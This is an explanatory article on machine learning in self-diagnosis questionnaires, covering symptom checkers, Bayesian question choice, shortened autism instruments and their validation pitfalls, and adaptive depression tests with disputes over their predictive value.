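# Machine-learned question selection in self-diagnosis questionnaires, and the risks of relying on the results

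## What self-diagnosis questionnaires do and how they are judged

A self-diagnosis questionnaire is any tool that asks people without medical training about their own health and gives them a result without involving a clinician. The result can be a score for a single condition, a list of conditions that might explain the symptoms, or triage advice (how urgently the person needs care and where to get it). These tools include paper forms in waiting rooms, phone apps, hospital web pages and general chatbots.

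For decades doctors wrote the questions, fixed their order and set the scoring rules. Machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by people, has taken over parts of that job. It can shorten a long form to the most informative questions, choose the next question based on the answers so far, or determine when to stop asking.

### Three kinds of tool

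The simplest tool is a fixed screening form for one condition, which gives everyone the same items (an item is one question with its allowed answers). The PHQ-9, a common form for depression, has nine. Each item names a problem, such as low mood or poor sleep, and the person marks how often it has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day". The total ranges from 0 to 27, and many clinics treat 10 or more as a reason to look further. Someone whose exhaustion comes from an underactive thyroid may score high, and the result will not point to the thyroid.

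A symptom checker covers many conditions, and a person's earlier answers determine the later questions. *Contrasting rule and machine learning based digital self triage systems* (Naved and Luo, 2024) describes how several of them work, including Symptomate, from the company Infermedica. A person first enters symptoms, risk factors and basic personal details. A statistical engine then chooses the remaining questions while weighing several conditions at once. At the end, it returns the most probable causes and one of five levels of care: self-care, a consultation, a consultation within 24 hours, emergency care or an ambulance.

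Many symptom checkers deliberately don't give a diagnosis. NHS 111 Online, the British health service's tool, directs people to the right care within the right time and is not designed to diagnose, according to a table of symptom checkers in Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors. Isabel's self-triage tool asks everyone the same seven questions, whatever their complaint, and returns one of four levels of urgency. Self Care Decisions gives people a list of rules to work through in order, crossing out those that don't apply, and the first rule they can't cross out determines the advice.

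The newest kind is a chatbot such as ChatGPT, which runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can hold a conversation. It has no fixed bank of questions. The person types whatever they like, and the model writes a reply, which may or may not include a question back. That makes it flexible, but nothing guarantees that the important question will come up. Naheed Ali, a physician whom Tanatarova (2026), in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*, interviewed for *Newsweek*, gives the example of a person who types that they are tired all the time and wants to know which supplements help. Ali expects them to get a neat list of iron, B12 and vitamin D, and perhaps no prompt to consider thyroid problems, anaemia, sleep apnoea or depression. (This is a doctor's guess at a typical exchange, not a measurement.)

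### Why the choice of questions matters

Buoy, another symptom checker, chooses from about 30,000 questions, but nobody will answer even 300. Naved and Luo report that rule-based tools ask 17.5 questions on average and machine-learned ones 29.2. The machine-learned tools probably ask more partly because more of them try to name a condition, which takes more information than deciding whether to send someone to a pharmacy or an emergency room. This may outweigh the questions they should save by choosing them well.

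Even at that length, many people give up partway. Naved and Luo call the drop-off high but give no figure. Someone who quits at question 20 usually gets no result, so a tool that would be very accurate after 60 questions can be less useful in practice than a cruder one that people finish.

The order of the questions matters as well as their number. In a simple branching questionnaire, each answer sends the person down one path and closes the others. Warner, Rutherford and Houtchens (1972), in *A Sequential Bayesean Approach to History Taking and Diagnosis*, pointed out that after one untypical answer, the program may never reach the questions that would have revealed the problem. They instead let every answer adjust the probabilities of all the diseases in the program, and closed no path until those probabilities justified it.

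### How one answer changes the probabilities

The adjustment follows Bayes' rule, which gives the updated probability of a condition after new evidence. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 70% of people who have a sore throat and feel unwell have a cold, 20% have flu and 10% have strep throat. The tool's next question is whether the person has a high fever. Suppose 10% of people with a cold would say yes, as would 90% of people with flu and 50% of people with strep.

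If the person says yes, multiplying each starting probability by the chance of a "yes" under that condition gives 7% for a cold, 18% for flu and 5% for strep, 30% in all. Dividing each by that total gives the new probabilities, so flu comes out at 18/30, or 60%.

| Condition | Before the question | Share who would say "yes" | After a "yes" | After a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 70% | 10% | 23% | 90% |
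| Flu | 20% | 90% | 60% | 3% |
| Strep throat | 10% | 50% | 17% | 7% |

In symbols, for condition $D_i$ out of a list of conditions $D_k$:

$$P(D_i \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{P(D_i)\,P(\text{yes} \mid D_i)}{\sum_k P(D_k)\,P(\text{yes} \mid D_k)}$$

If the tool asks "Are you tired?" instead of the fever question, and 80% of people with each of the three conditions would say yes, the answer doesn't change the probabilities. Every row shrinks by the same factor, and the division restores it. The question takes up the person's time without helping the tool tell the conditions apart. Machine learning is mostly used in these questionnaires to find questions like the one about fever and avoid questions like the one about tiredness.

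*Sequential Diagnosis by Computer* (Borst, 1999), a commentary on the early programs, describes two well-known weaknesses of the rule. In its usual form, the rule assumes that answers are independent of one another once the disease is known, which is rarely true in medicine. Breathlessness on the stairs and breathlessness on a hill are nearly the same fact, but a naive program counts it twice. The rule also struggles with a patient who has two diseases at once, because the patient matches neither disease's profile.

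Warner and colleagues partly addressed each problem. When a general question, such as whether the patient had chest pain, led to detailed ones about where and when it occurred and what brought it on, their program ignored the general answer and calculated only with the details. Whenever a diagnosis passed a probability of 0.90, the program recorded it, reset all the diseases to equal probabilities and began a new line of questioning. One sample printout therefore listed both an inflammation of the sac around the heart and an enlarged prostate as possible diagnoses for the same man.

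### Measures of accuracy

How a questionnaire should be judged depends on the kind of result it gives. A screening form either flags a person or clears them, and it is judged by its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the form flags, and specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it clears. If a form flags 85 of 100 people with depression and clears 90 of 100 people without it, its sensitivity is 85% and its specificity is 90%. Lowering the cut-off score raises sensitivity but usually reduces specificity. A form that flags everybody has 100% sensitivity but 0% specificity, so either number alone means little.

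People flagged by a questionnaire want to know how likely they are to have the condition. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the condition, measures this. It falls as the condition gets rarer, even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

For tools that return a list, the usual measure is top-5 accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first five suggestions. Accuracy depends heavily on how many suggestions are counted. Naved and Luo cite a comparison of 23 symptom checkers on vignettes (written descriptions of patients) in which the correct diagnosis came first in 34% of cases and was in the first twenty in 58%. However, a list of twenty possible diagnoses may not help a worried reader much.

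Undertriage is triage advice less urgent than the case requires, such as telling a person with a heart attack to rest at home. Overtriage is advice more urgent than the case requires, such as sending a person with a cold to an emergency room. Undertriage can be fatal, while overtriage wastes money and fills waiting rooms. A tool can eliminate undertriage by sending everyone to hospital, so a report that gives only one of the two rates is reason for suspicion.

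Calculating either rate requires knowing the right advice, which is often uncertain, and clinicians disagree about where to send the same patient. Naved and Luo describe a 30-year-old in Chicago whose knee became unstable after basketball, without pain or swelling, and who needs an orthopaedic consultation. Starting with a physiotherapist takes three steps and costs about $1,250. Starting with a family doctor in person takes four steps and costs about $1,400, while starting with the orthopaedic surgeon takes four steps and costs about $1,500. All the routes end in the same care, so calling one "correct" is a judgement about cost and convenience as much as about medicine. The right advice for a suspected stroke is much less open to argument, so accuracy figures for emergencies deserve more trust.

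### From heart clinics to chatbots

According to Toronto, Veasy and Warner (1963), Bayes' rule was first used in computer diagnosis in 1961. They applied it to heart defects present from birth in *Evaluation of a Computer Program for Diagnosis of Congenital Heart Disease*. The next step was to let the program choose which tests to run, as Gorry (1967) did in his MIT doctoral thesis, *A System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis*. He counted both a simple question to the patient and an exploratory operation as tests, each with a cost on the same scale. On twelve real cases of bone tumour, his program reached the same diagnoses when it selected tests one at a time as when it was given every finding, and it needed about 17 findings per case instead of 30.

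*Sequential Diagnosis by Computer* (Gorry and Barnett, 1968) applied the idea to medical diagnosis. Its program weighed the risk of making a diagnosis now against the cost of another test and the value of what the test might reveal. It also assigned different costs to different mistakes. In Borst's illustration, mistaking a malignant tumour for a benign one might cost 1,000,000 units, and the reverse error 100,000. None of the accuracy measures above accounts for this difference by itself.

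In 1972 F. T. de Dombal followed with a Bayesian program for abdominal pain. In all of these systems clinicians supplied the findings. The program that Warner and colleagues published the same year comes closest to a modern symptom checker, because patients answered the questions themselves at a terminal in a hospital's admission clinic. It covered 134 diseases and 320 questions, at least 50 of which everyone had to answer, and the average patient finished in under ten minutes. The probabilities in its table began as the team's estimates. The team then recruited ten consultants and stored each patient's answers with the diagnosis at discharge, so that they could correct the estimates using observed frequencies, which is a form of learning from data. Warner and colleagues had not yet compared the program's accuracy with a doctor's, and its printout went to the physician, never to the patient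 alone.

Enthusiasm for diagnostic programs exceeded their use, and *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, a 1987 review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reported that few if any were then active as consultants to physicians. The first tools to reach the public grew out of telephone advice lines, where nurses followed written triage rules by Barton Schmitt and David Thompson that 95% of American nurse call centres now use. By 2000 Schmitt had a version for parents to use on their own, according to the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine's *A Brief Look at the History and Future of Patient-Facing Symptom Checkers*. In 2012 the company Isabel Healthcare released a patient version of its diagnostic tool for doctors. ChatGPT, which millions of people already use for other purposes, followed in November 2022.

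### How many people use them

In a poll from February and March 2026, the health policy organisation KFF (2026) found that 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. This included 27% of adults who had looked up symptoms or conditions and 16% who had sought help deciding whether to see a doctor. A separate KFF (2026) poll in May put monthly use at 29%, up from 17% two years earlier.

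The survey data closest to self-diagnosis come from Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults. A quarter said they use chatbots to figure out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. Among adults under 30, 44% use chatbots for at least one of the health reasons on Pew's list, compared with 17% of those aged 65 and over. These shares depend on how the question is worded. Eight months earlier, 22% told Pew they get health information from chatbots at least sometimes. All of these polls cover only chatbots, so they leave out people who use only a traditional symptom checker or a screening form.

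Naved and Luo checked the websites of 647 US health systems, each with at least three hospitals and $250 million in patient revenue, and found no public self-triage tool on 598 of them, about 92%. Their count would miss tools behind a patient login. Six of the remaining 49 had a tool for COVID-19 only. The most common product, Clearstep, appeared on 13 sites and combines Schmitt's rules with a language model that handles the conversation. Some of the others are barely questionnaires. On the sites with Bright.MD, the person searches for a complaint and sees a list of emergency symptoms, and clicking "next" counts as a statement that they have none of them. Ada, which recalculates the probability of each disease and selects every question based on the answers so far, was on four sites, and Buoy was on one.

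## Cutting a long questionnaire down to the questions that matter

Many questionnaires that clinicians trust are far too long to complete alone on a phone. The Autism Diagnostic Interview-Revised (ADI-R), which a trained professional goes through with a parent, has 93 items and can take two and a half hours. Item reduction shortens such an instrument by keeping only the items that best predict the result. Autism researchers have done this since at least 2012, and their work shows most of the ways it can go wrong.

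### How a long form becomes a short one

The work starts with a table in which each row is a person, each column holds the answers to one question, and a final column, the label, holds the diagnosis. The label matters most because it is what the model will learn to predict.

The researchers then set aside some people's data, train the model on the rest (the training data), and test its predictions on the data they set aside. When they have too few people for that, they use cross-validation. They divide everyone into, say, ten groups, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on each group once.

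Several kinds of model can rank the items. A decision tree splits people by their answers to one item, then splits each branch by another, and at every step picks the item that best separates those with the condition from those without. Items that the tree never uses can go. A random forest grows hundreds of such trees on random samples of the people and items, and ranks each item by how much it helped across all of them. Penalised regression gives each item $j$ a weight $\beta_j$, adds up the weighted answers, and makes large weights costly:

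$$\min_{\beta}\ \Big[\text{prediction error}(\beta) + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|\Big]$$

When $\lambda$ is zero, nearly every item has some weight. As $\lambda$ grows, more weights become exactly zero, and those items can be cut from the form. Levy, Duda and colleagues (*Sparsifying machine learning models identify stable subsets of predictive features*, 2017) applied sparse models, which rely on few items, to the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS), a session in which a clinician watches a child and rates their behaviour. They hoped these smaller sets of items would generalise better to ordinary clinic patients.

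The last step is to decide how many items to keep. One method, forward selection, starts with an empty form and repeatedly adds the item that helps most, until adding more no longer helps. Duda, Ma and colleagues (2016), in *Use of machine learning for behavioral distinction of autism and ADHD*, used this method on a 65-item questionnaire and found that five items could distinguish 2,775 people with autism from 150 with ADHD, with an AUC of 0.965. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the condition than to a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

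### Seven questions out of 93

The best-known early claim comes from Wall, Dally and colleagues (2012), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence to Shorten the Behavioral Diagnosis of Autism*. They wanted to speed up diagnosis because families could wait as long as 13 months for one after a first screening. They used cross-validation to compare 15 algorithms on complete ADI-R answers from a research collection, covering 891 children with autism and 75 without.

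The best model was a decision tree that used seven items. These cover the age when something unusual first became evident, understanding of simple language, back-and-forth conversation, eye contact, imaginative play, imaginative play with other children, and group play. Each answer raises or lowers a running score, and the result depends on whether the total is negative or positive. The tree correctly classified all 891 children with autism and misclassified one of the other 75, an accuracy of 99.9%.

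One of the 15 algorithms uses a single item, and it was right 98.9% of the time. If one question can separate two groups that well, the groups were very different to begin with. The comparison left out the children in the collection who had narrowly missed the criteria for autism, though they are the ones a parent or doctor would most want advice about.

Wall and colleagues then tested the seven-item tree on two other collections. It correctly identified 1,975 of 1,976 children with autism, but only nine of the 17 children without it. The other eight had all scored in the autism spectrum range on the ADOS, so the tree may have been right about some of them. In any case, 17 children are too few to estimate specificity reliably.

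To add more children without autism, the team simulated 1,000 by drawing each answer at random from the answers of real children without autism. The tree correctly classified 999 of them. This result adds little because the simulated children were mostly reshuffled versions of children the tree had already learned from. On a harder set of 1,000, with random answers that fell just short of the ADI-R's cut-offs, specificity dropped to 93.8%.

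### The replication

Three years later another research group reran the analysis on a newer, larger download of the same collection, and on a second collection that had 218 children without an ADI-R diagnosis of autism. The researchers scored the results by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Plain accuracy is misleading when one group of children is much larger than the other. A program that labelled all 966 children in the 2012 data as autistic would have had 92% accuracy but 50% balanced accuracy.

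| Children with autism compared with | Seven items | All items |
|---|---|---|
| Clear non-cases only (first collection) | 99% | 99% |
| Near misses only (first collection) | 78% | 79% |
| Near misses and clear non-cases (first collection) | 89% | 88% |
| Near misses and clear non-cases (second collection) | 80% | 87% |

The original result replicated on the easy comparison. Including the near misses lowered the scores of both the short form and the full set of items a great deal, so the drop came from who was in the sample, not from the length of the form. The short form did clearly worse than the long one only in the second collection, which had not been used to choose the seven items. Its sensitivity there was 68%, against 84% for all the items.

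In the same year, Wall's group had also claimed that eight of the 29 ratings in the ADOS would be enough, but that claim fared worse. When the second group repeated the selection on the newer download, the algorithm chose nine ratings, only five of them from the original eight. The original eight alone gave a balanced accuracy of 87%, while the 21 discarded ratings gave 95%. That download had only 12 children without autism, so the gap may be due to chance. In the second collection, which had 102 such children, the discarded ratings did about as well as the original eight (95% against 94%).

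Another objection to the ADOS claim was that cutting 29 ratings to eight would not shorten the session. A clinician may base a rating on anything the child does in any part of the session, so eight reliable ratings still require the full 30 to 45 minutes. A shorter ADI-R interview could save time, since at least some of its questions can be asked separately.

### When the label comes from the answers

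The labels in the 2012 ADI-R study came from a rule that adds up a child's ADI-R answers and compares the totals with cut-offs, so the tree learned to predict the rule's result from some of the same answers. The standard ADI-R rule also requires that signs of autism appeared before the age of three, and the age at which they first appeared is one of the seven items. Testing against these labels measures how well the short form agrees with the long one, including where the long one is wrong, but not how well either detects autism. Circular labels are easy to miss in a write-up because "diagnosis" may only mean "scored above the cut-off". Accuracy close to 100% is a good reason to check how the labels were assigned.

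Sollis, Wall and Washington (2025) tested such a form against real diagnoses in *Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses*. (Wall also led the 2012 study.) They used the QCHAT-10, a ten-question checklist for toddlers on which a score above three counts as positive. They had answers for 1,054 toddlers from a New Zealand app and 506 from an online form in Saudi Arabia, with labels calculated from the scores. For each dataset, they trained a model and repeatedly dropped the least useful items until four remained. They then tested both models on 252 Polish toddlers whom specialists had either diagnosed with autism or found to be developing typically.

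| Four-item model trained on | Tested against | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand scores | Questionnaire scores | 91% | 88% |
| New Zealand scores | Polish diagnoses | 79% | 80% |
| Saudi scores | Questionnaire scores | 94% | 91% |
| Saudi scores | Polish diagnoses | 74% | 85% |
| Polish diagnoses | Polish diagnoses | 84% | 90% |

The models missed 6% to 9% of the toddlers who were positive on the questionnaire, but 21% to 26% of those a specialist had diagnosed. Some of that increase must come from differences in language, culture and recruitment, which the study can't separate from the effect of using diagnoses instead of questionnaire results. The Polish comparison group was also easier to classify than the children at a real clinic, many of whom have speech delays or other conditions. Both models kept the items on pretend play, following a parent's gaze and simple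 gestures, which is mildly encouraging. Sollis and colleagues still recommend using all ten questions until someone has tested a shorter version locally on children with clinical diagnoses.

### When chance picks the items

Selecting questions is a form of learning, so it can fit noise in the data. Suppose 60 people, half of them ill, answer 100 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. By luck, the best five questions will each match the diagnosis for about 38 or 39 people. A majority vote of those five would be right for about three quarters of the group, but for only about half of 60 new people.

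Cross-validation can overstate the accuracy of a five-question version if researchers choose the questions using everyone's data before cross-validating, because the people in each test group have then helped to pick the questions. Researchers can avoid this by repeating the selection within each round, using only that round's training data. Even then, the resulting accuracy describes the selection procedure rather than the final list, which comes from a last run on everyone and may differ from the lists that were tested.

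Chance also affects which questions are selected. Abbas, Garberson and colleagues (2017), in *Machine learning approach for early detection of autism*, built a parent questionnaire for Cognoa, a company that makes autism screening software. They trained a random forest on ADI-R records and kept the 20 highest-ranked features (each feature is a particular answer to one item). The 20 features changed from run to run, and the AUC varied between 0.932 and 0.950. Many ADI-R questions overlap, so several different sets looked equally good in training, and small differences in sampling determined which one was chosen.

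To solve this, they ran the selection 100 times, each time on a random 90% of the data, and counted how often each feature made the top 20. They kept the 30 most frequent and picked the final 20 from those. After that the procedure usually returned the same set, and the AUC was 0.958.

They found a second source of false patterns in how the ADI-R codes its answers. For the item on mixing up pronouns, 0 to 3 are degrees of severity, but 8 means that the question doesn't apply, for example because the child doesn't yet speak in phrases. A model that treats each code as a separate category can learn to rely on the 8s. The team recoded the answers so that the model could no longer use an 8, or a 9 for a missing answer.

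### A checklist of 77 items, cut to 16 or 13

A more recent study has several of the same problems as the older ones. In *A Machine Learning–Based Framework to Shorten the Questionnaire for Assessing Autism Intervention* (2025), Dong, Xu and colleagues set out to shorten the Autism Treatment Evaluation Checklist, which has 77 items that caregivers fill in to track a child's symptoms during therapy. They wanted one short form to follow change over time and another to estimate severity at a single moment. Their data came from 60 autistic children at one therapy provider, whose caregivers had completed the checklist twice, on average 36 weeks apart.

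The researchers randomly split the children six times, each time fitting models to 70% of them and testing on the other 30%. For each split, they searched for the sets of one to seven items whose changes best predicted the change in the total score. The seven-item sets explained 92% to 96% of the variation among the training children. But there are about 2.4 billion ways to choose seven items from 77, and each training set had only 42 children, so some combination was almost bound to fit. The total is also the sum of the items, so some agreement is guaranteed.

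The selection was unstable. Over six shuffles, four different items came out as the best single predictor, and no item appeared in more than three of the six seven-item sets. The average error on the held-out children was 5.0 in one shuffle and 12.8 in another.

Dong and colleagues turned these lists into one form by sorting the items into topics and keeping, for most topics, the candidate item with the strongest statistical evidence of change during therapy. That left 16 items. Most of the scores that changed had improved, so this form will tend to show more progress than the full checklist would. The error figures cover sets of up to seven items, not the 16-item form.

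The severity form is harder to defend. The team divided the full score into mild, moderate and severe, drew 1,250 random sets of items for each length, scaled up each set's total and checked whether it fell in the same band as the full score. With 13 items the average accuracy passed 80%, and they report this figure for their 13-item form. But it describes items chosen at random, so it is no evidence for the particular 13 they recommend. The team lists the single provider, the small sample and the risk of overfitting (learning the quirks of the training data) from an exhaustive search as limits of their work.

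### Asking only the short form

Wall and colleagues took the seven answers from completed 93-item interviews and never had an interviewer ask a parent only those seven questions. The question about age at first signs is number 86, so parents had usually discussed their child's development at length with a trained interviewer before answering it. A parent who reads the same question on a phone, with no one to explain it, may answer differently.

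Abbas and colleagues measured how much this can reduce accuracy. Parents of children at three autism centres answered the short questionnaire on their own devices, and a psychologist then diagnosed each child. The versions of the questionnaire had AUCs between 0.95 and 0.97 in cross-validation on the clinical records, but only 0.62 to 0.68 on the new children. Allowing the tool to decline to answer for up to a quarter of the children raised the AUC to 0.72, compared with 0.99 in cross-validation. Repeating the selection 100 times had made the list of items stable but did not prevent this drop.

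Untrained parents replaced professional interviewers, a few minutes replaced an interview of up to four hours, and simpler wording replaced clinical terms, all at once. Cross-validation can't detect the effects of these changes because every fold comes from the same clinical records. The questionnaire still did better on these children than two established parent checklists, the M-CHAT and the Child Behavior Checklist, so the low figures partly reflect how hard the problem is for any short form.

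### Questionnaires from Reddit posts

All of these projects began with a long form written by experts. Ashkenazi, Yom-Tov and Vardi David (2020), in *Generating medical screening questionnaires through analysis of social media data*, tried to do without one. They searched Reddit posts for early signs of endometriosis (a chronic gynaecological disease), lupus and gout, which often take a long time to diagnose.

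For each disease, the researchers trained a program to find users of the disease's forums who said they had a diagnosis, then collected those users' earlier posts in unrelated forums. The comparison group was people who had mentioned common symptoms of the disease in a general medical forum but had not posted in the disease's forums. For endometriosis, this gave 172 users with the disease and 273 without. The researchers grouped symptoms with similar meanings and trained decision trees on which groups each user had mentioned. They limited the trees to six levels so that nobody would have to answer more than six questions. One of the researchers then read sample posts and turned each branching point into a question.

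The trees separated the groups only weakly, with AUCs of 0.60 for endometriosis, 0.61 for lupus and 0.68 for gout. Noisy labels are probably part of the reason. At the chosen setting, the program that found endometriosis patients wrongly included about 30% of the users who didn't have the disease. The trees also learned from what people happened to mention rather than what they would say if asked. Someone who never wrote about losing weight may well have lost some.

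To validate the questionnaires, the team showed doctors each path through the tree and asked them to rate, on a five-point scale, whether a patient with those answers should be screened for the disease. The correlation between the doctors' ratings and the tree's probabilities (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none) was 0.58 for endometriosis, 0.40 for lupus and 0.27 for gout. The doctors rated half of the paths twice, and their agreement with themselves on lupus was 0.95, so inconsistency in their own ratings can't explain the low correlation for that disease.

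The doctors could judge whether a path made medical sense, and their criticisms were useful. Some questions lumped together unrelated symptoms, such as stomach pain and chest pain. Some paths were too short to support a conclusion, and none of the questions covered how long a symptom had lasted, how bad it was or when it started. The doctors' ratings are less reliable where the trees use questions doctors don't usually ask. One doctor dismissed a gout question about beer because most people drink it, although research links beer to gout attacks.

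The doctors rated only hypothetical cases, and no patient filled in the questionnaire, so they could not establish whether people who give these answers have the disease. Ashkenazi and colleagues call the work preliminary, and they had not yet measured how the questionnaires would perform in the general population.

### Checks for a short form

Anyone who builds or buys a shortened questionnaire can ask for evidence on each of these points.

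1. The label comes from outside the questionnaire. A clinician's diagnosis qualifies, and so does something that happens later. A systematic review, *Machine learning in the development and application of patient-reported outcome measures*, describes a team that cut 73 items to seven to predict lasting pain after surgery. Whether the pain persists isn't a sum of the earlier answers.

2. The comparison group consists of people who might really take the questionnaire. *Identifying predictive features of autism spectrum disorders in a clinical sample* is a good model. It compared 385 adolescents and adults with autism with 288 whom clinicians had suspected of autism but who turned out not to have it. Five ADOS items came close to the full instrument, with an AUC of 0.87 by Sollis and colleagues' account. That is a more believable figure than 99.9%.

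3. The researchers repeated the selection many times and report how often each item survived. Rababa, Yamin and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Heart Disease and Reducing Survey Time Using Machine Learning Algorithms*, drew 300 samples from a US health survey and kept the ten of its 21 questions that their models chose most often, including age, general health and high blood pressure. Accuracy with a simple regression model went from 77% to 76%.

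4. The test reports sensitivity and specificity separately, with enough people behind each. In the same heart survey, where nine in ten respondents had no heart disease, one random forest was right 87% of the time while finding only 10% of the people who had it.

5. The chosen items beat cheap alternatives on the same people: the best single question, and random sets of the same length. The long form belongs in the comparison too, to show what the shortening costs.

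6. Someone has timed it. Rababa and colleagues did, and report that the ten-question survey took 78% less time. But they timed two different groups of 15 people, and dropping about half of the questions should save about half of the time, so the true saving is probably smaller.

7. People have answered the short form on its own, and clinicians have then diagnosed them without relying on it. Duda, Daniels and Wall (2016), in *Clinical Evaluation of a Novel and Mobile Autism Risk Assessment*, gave a seven-question electronic form to 222 children's families at their first visit to a developmental clinic, where 69 of the children went on to receive an autism diagnosis. Its sensitivity was 89.9% (with a margin of error from 83% to 97%) and its specificity 79.7% (73% to 86%). At those rates about two thirds of the flagged children had autism. If the form performed the same way among all US eight-year-olds,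 of whom about 1 in 31 has an autism diagnosis, only about one flagged child in eight would have it.

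## Choosing the next question from the answers so far

A shortened form still asks everyone the same questions, including some whose answers are nearly certain in advance. Someone who has just said they sleep well gains little from three more questions about insomnia. An adaptive questionnaire uses the earlier answers to choose the next question. How it chooses depends on whether the tool is measuring the severity of one condition or distinguishing between several.

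### Matching questions to severity

Adaptive tests come from education. *Development of a Computerized Adaptive Test for Depression* (Gibbons, Weiss and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a mathematics test taken by both a fourth-grader and a graduate student. Most of the questions will be too hard for the fourth-grader or too easy for the graduate student. A better test starts with a question of medium difficulty, then gives a harder one after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer.

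Item response theory turns this into arithmetic by placing people and questions on the same scale. In its two-parameter form, the chance that a person says yes to an item is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(t-b)}}$$

Here $t$ is the person's level of the trait, such as severity of depression, on a scale where 0 is typically the average and most people fall between −2 and 2. $b$ is the level at which half of people would say yes, so only severely affected people tend to say yes to a question with a high $b$. $a$ is how sharply the chance of a yes rises around $b$, so a question with a low $a$ gets similar answers from mildly and severely affected people.

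How much an item helps to pin down $t$ is its information:

$$I = a^2 P(1-P)$$

This is largest when $P$ is one half, because the answer is then hardest to predict. In an invented example, suppose a person's answers so far put $t$ at 1.5, which is fairly severe, and two items are left, both with $a = 1.5$.

| Item | $b$ | Chance of "yes" at $t = 1.5$ | Information at $t = 1.5$ | Information at $t = -1$ |
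|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have you felt low? | 0 | 90% | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Have you been too low to get out of bed? | 2 | 32% | 0.49 | 0.02 |

The program should ask this person about getting out of bed. It should ask somebody at −1, who is doing better than average, about feeling low. After each answer it re-estimates $t$, calculates each remaining item's information at the new estimate, and asks the item with the most.

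The standard error, the typical size of the error in $t$, is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information collected. A standard error of 0.3 therefore requires total information of about 11. A yes-or-no item with $a = 1.5$ supplies at most 0.56, so the test would need at least 20 of them. Items with several graded answers ("a little of the time", "most of the time") usually carry more information, which is one reason adaptive depression tests can finish sooner.

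### An adaptive depression test

Gibbons and colleagues built the Computerized Adaptive Test–Depression Inventory (CAT-DI). They collected 452 items after reviewing more than 100 existing scales and reworded them to cover the past two weeks. They used the answers of 798 people to estimate each item's statistical properties, and kept 389 of the items.

Depression is not quite a single trait. Two questions about sleep share something besides depression, and a model with only one trait would count that shared part twice and overstate the precision of its estimate. Bayes' rule has the same problem with overlapping symptoms. The team therefore let each item measure overall depression plus one of five narrower areas: mood, thinking, behaviour, physical symptoms and suicidal thoughts.

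Gibbons and colleagues print two people's tests in full. Both began with "I felt depressed". One person answered "a little of the time", which put the estimate at −0.71, and the program then asked about low spirits. The other answered "most of the time", which put the estimate at 0.47, and the program then asked whether life had felt not worth living. The first test ended after 11 items at −0.89, and the second after 12 at 1.03. The team converts these scores into a 33% and a 99% probability of major depression, and would not consider the first person currently depressed. The 33% is based on a group of patients of whom nearly half had major depression, so in a general population the same score would mean a much lower probability.

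To measure how much accuracy the adaptive test loses, the researchers simulated it on the recorded answers of 308 people who had completed all 389 items. With a target standard error of 0.3, it needed 12 items on average (between 7 and 22), and its scores correlated at 0.95 with those from the full bank. Loosening the target to 0.4 lowered the average to six items and the correlation to 0.92. The 12-item version took a median of 2.3 minutes, against 52 minutes for the full bank.

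The 308 people had also helped to calibrate the items, and, as with the short autism forms, agreement with the full bank doesn't show that the test detects depression. To check that, clinicians interviewed 292 patients and diagnosed 146 of them with major depression. At its lowest cut-off, the test flagged 92% of these 146 patients and cleared 88% of 100 healthy volunteers, the two figures in the paper's summary. But patients who had received treatment in the past two years and weren't currently depressed are much harder to tell apart from depressed people, and the test cleared only 64% of them. A higher cut-off cleared 85% of this group but flagged 82% of the depressed patients, and a still higher one cleared 98% and flagged 63%.

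The program chooses the items that will most sharpen its estimate of severity, wherever on the scale the person is. Gibbons and colleagues acknowledge that if the aim were only to decide who is depressed, it would be better to choose items that are most precise near the border between healthy and depressed. If the formula hasn't selected the question about suicide by the end, the program asks it anyway, and a positive answer alerts whoever is running the test.

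### The dispute over its accuracy

The CAT-DI paper compares the test with three older depression scales in graphs and a sentence describing them. *Can A Computer Measure Your Mood?*, an article in the magazine Discover, found no statistics for the comparison and measured the bars on the graphs in pixels instead. By that improvised method, the CAT-DI separated people with no, minor and major depression about as well as the CES-D, a 20-item paper form from 1977.

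The same writer asked whether the adaptive part was needed. In a 2010 study of another depression bank, an adaptive test did only marginally better than a fixed form made of the best items, and a simple branching rule did about as well as the adaptive test. One of the CAT-DI's developers co-wrote that study, yet the CAT-DI paper doesn't compare its test with a fixed form of the best items. The bank in the 2010 study had only 28 items. An adaptive test might have more of an advantage with the CAT-DI's 389 items to choose from, but only that comparison would show whether it does.

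A sister test, the CAD-MDD, is designed to classify people rather than measure severity, and asks four items on average. Its developers reported a positive predictive value of 0.66. The psychiatrist Bernard Carroll objected that about 20% of the people in their sample were depressed, compared with about 5% of adults in primary care. Using the test's cross-validated sensitivity of 94% and specificity of 82%, Carroll (2014), in *CAD-MDD*, calculated that the value at 5% would be 0.22, meaning that fewer than one in four people flagged would have the condition.

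Gibbons, Hooker and colleagues (2014), in *Dr Gibbons and Colleagues Reply*, answered with figures from a community clinic where 14.8% of people were depressed. The test identified all of them and correctly gave a negative result to 88% of the others, for a positive predictive value of 0.59. They called this a far cry from Carroll's estimate, but the two numbers don't conflict because they describe different populations. The predictive value would be only about 0.30 at a prevalence of 5%, even with the better accuracy found at the community clinic.

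Carroll had also guessed that specificity among the psychiatric patients was no better than 50%. The reply gives 85% for the Pittsburgh clinic but doesn't make clear whether that figure includes the healthy volunteers, who had raised specificity considerably in the CAT-DI study. The reply's best argument is that the CAD-MDD would miss fewer cases than the PHQ-9, which misses about 26 of every 100 people with major depression in primary care. The CAD-MDD would miss about five if it performs there as it did in psychiatric clinics, but at the time the developers were still collecting the data to check this.

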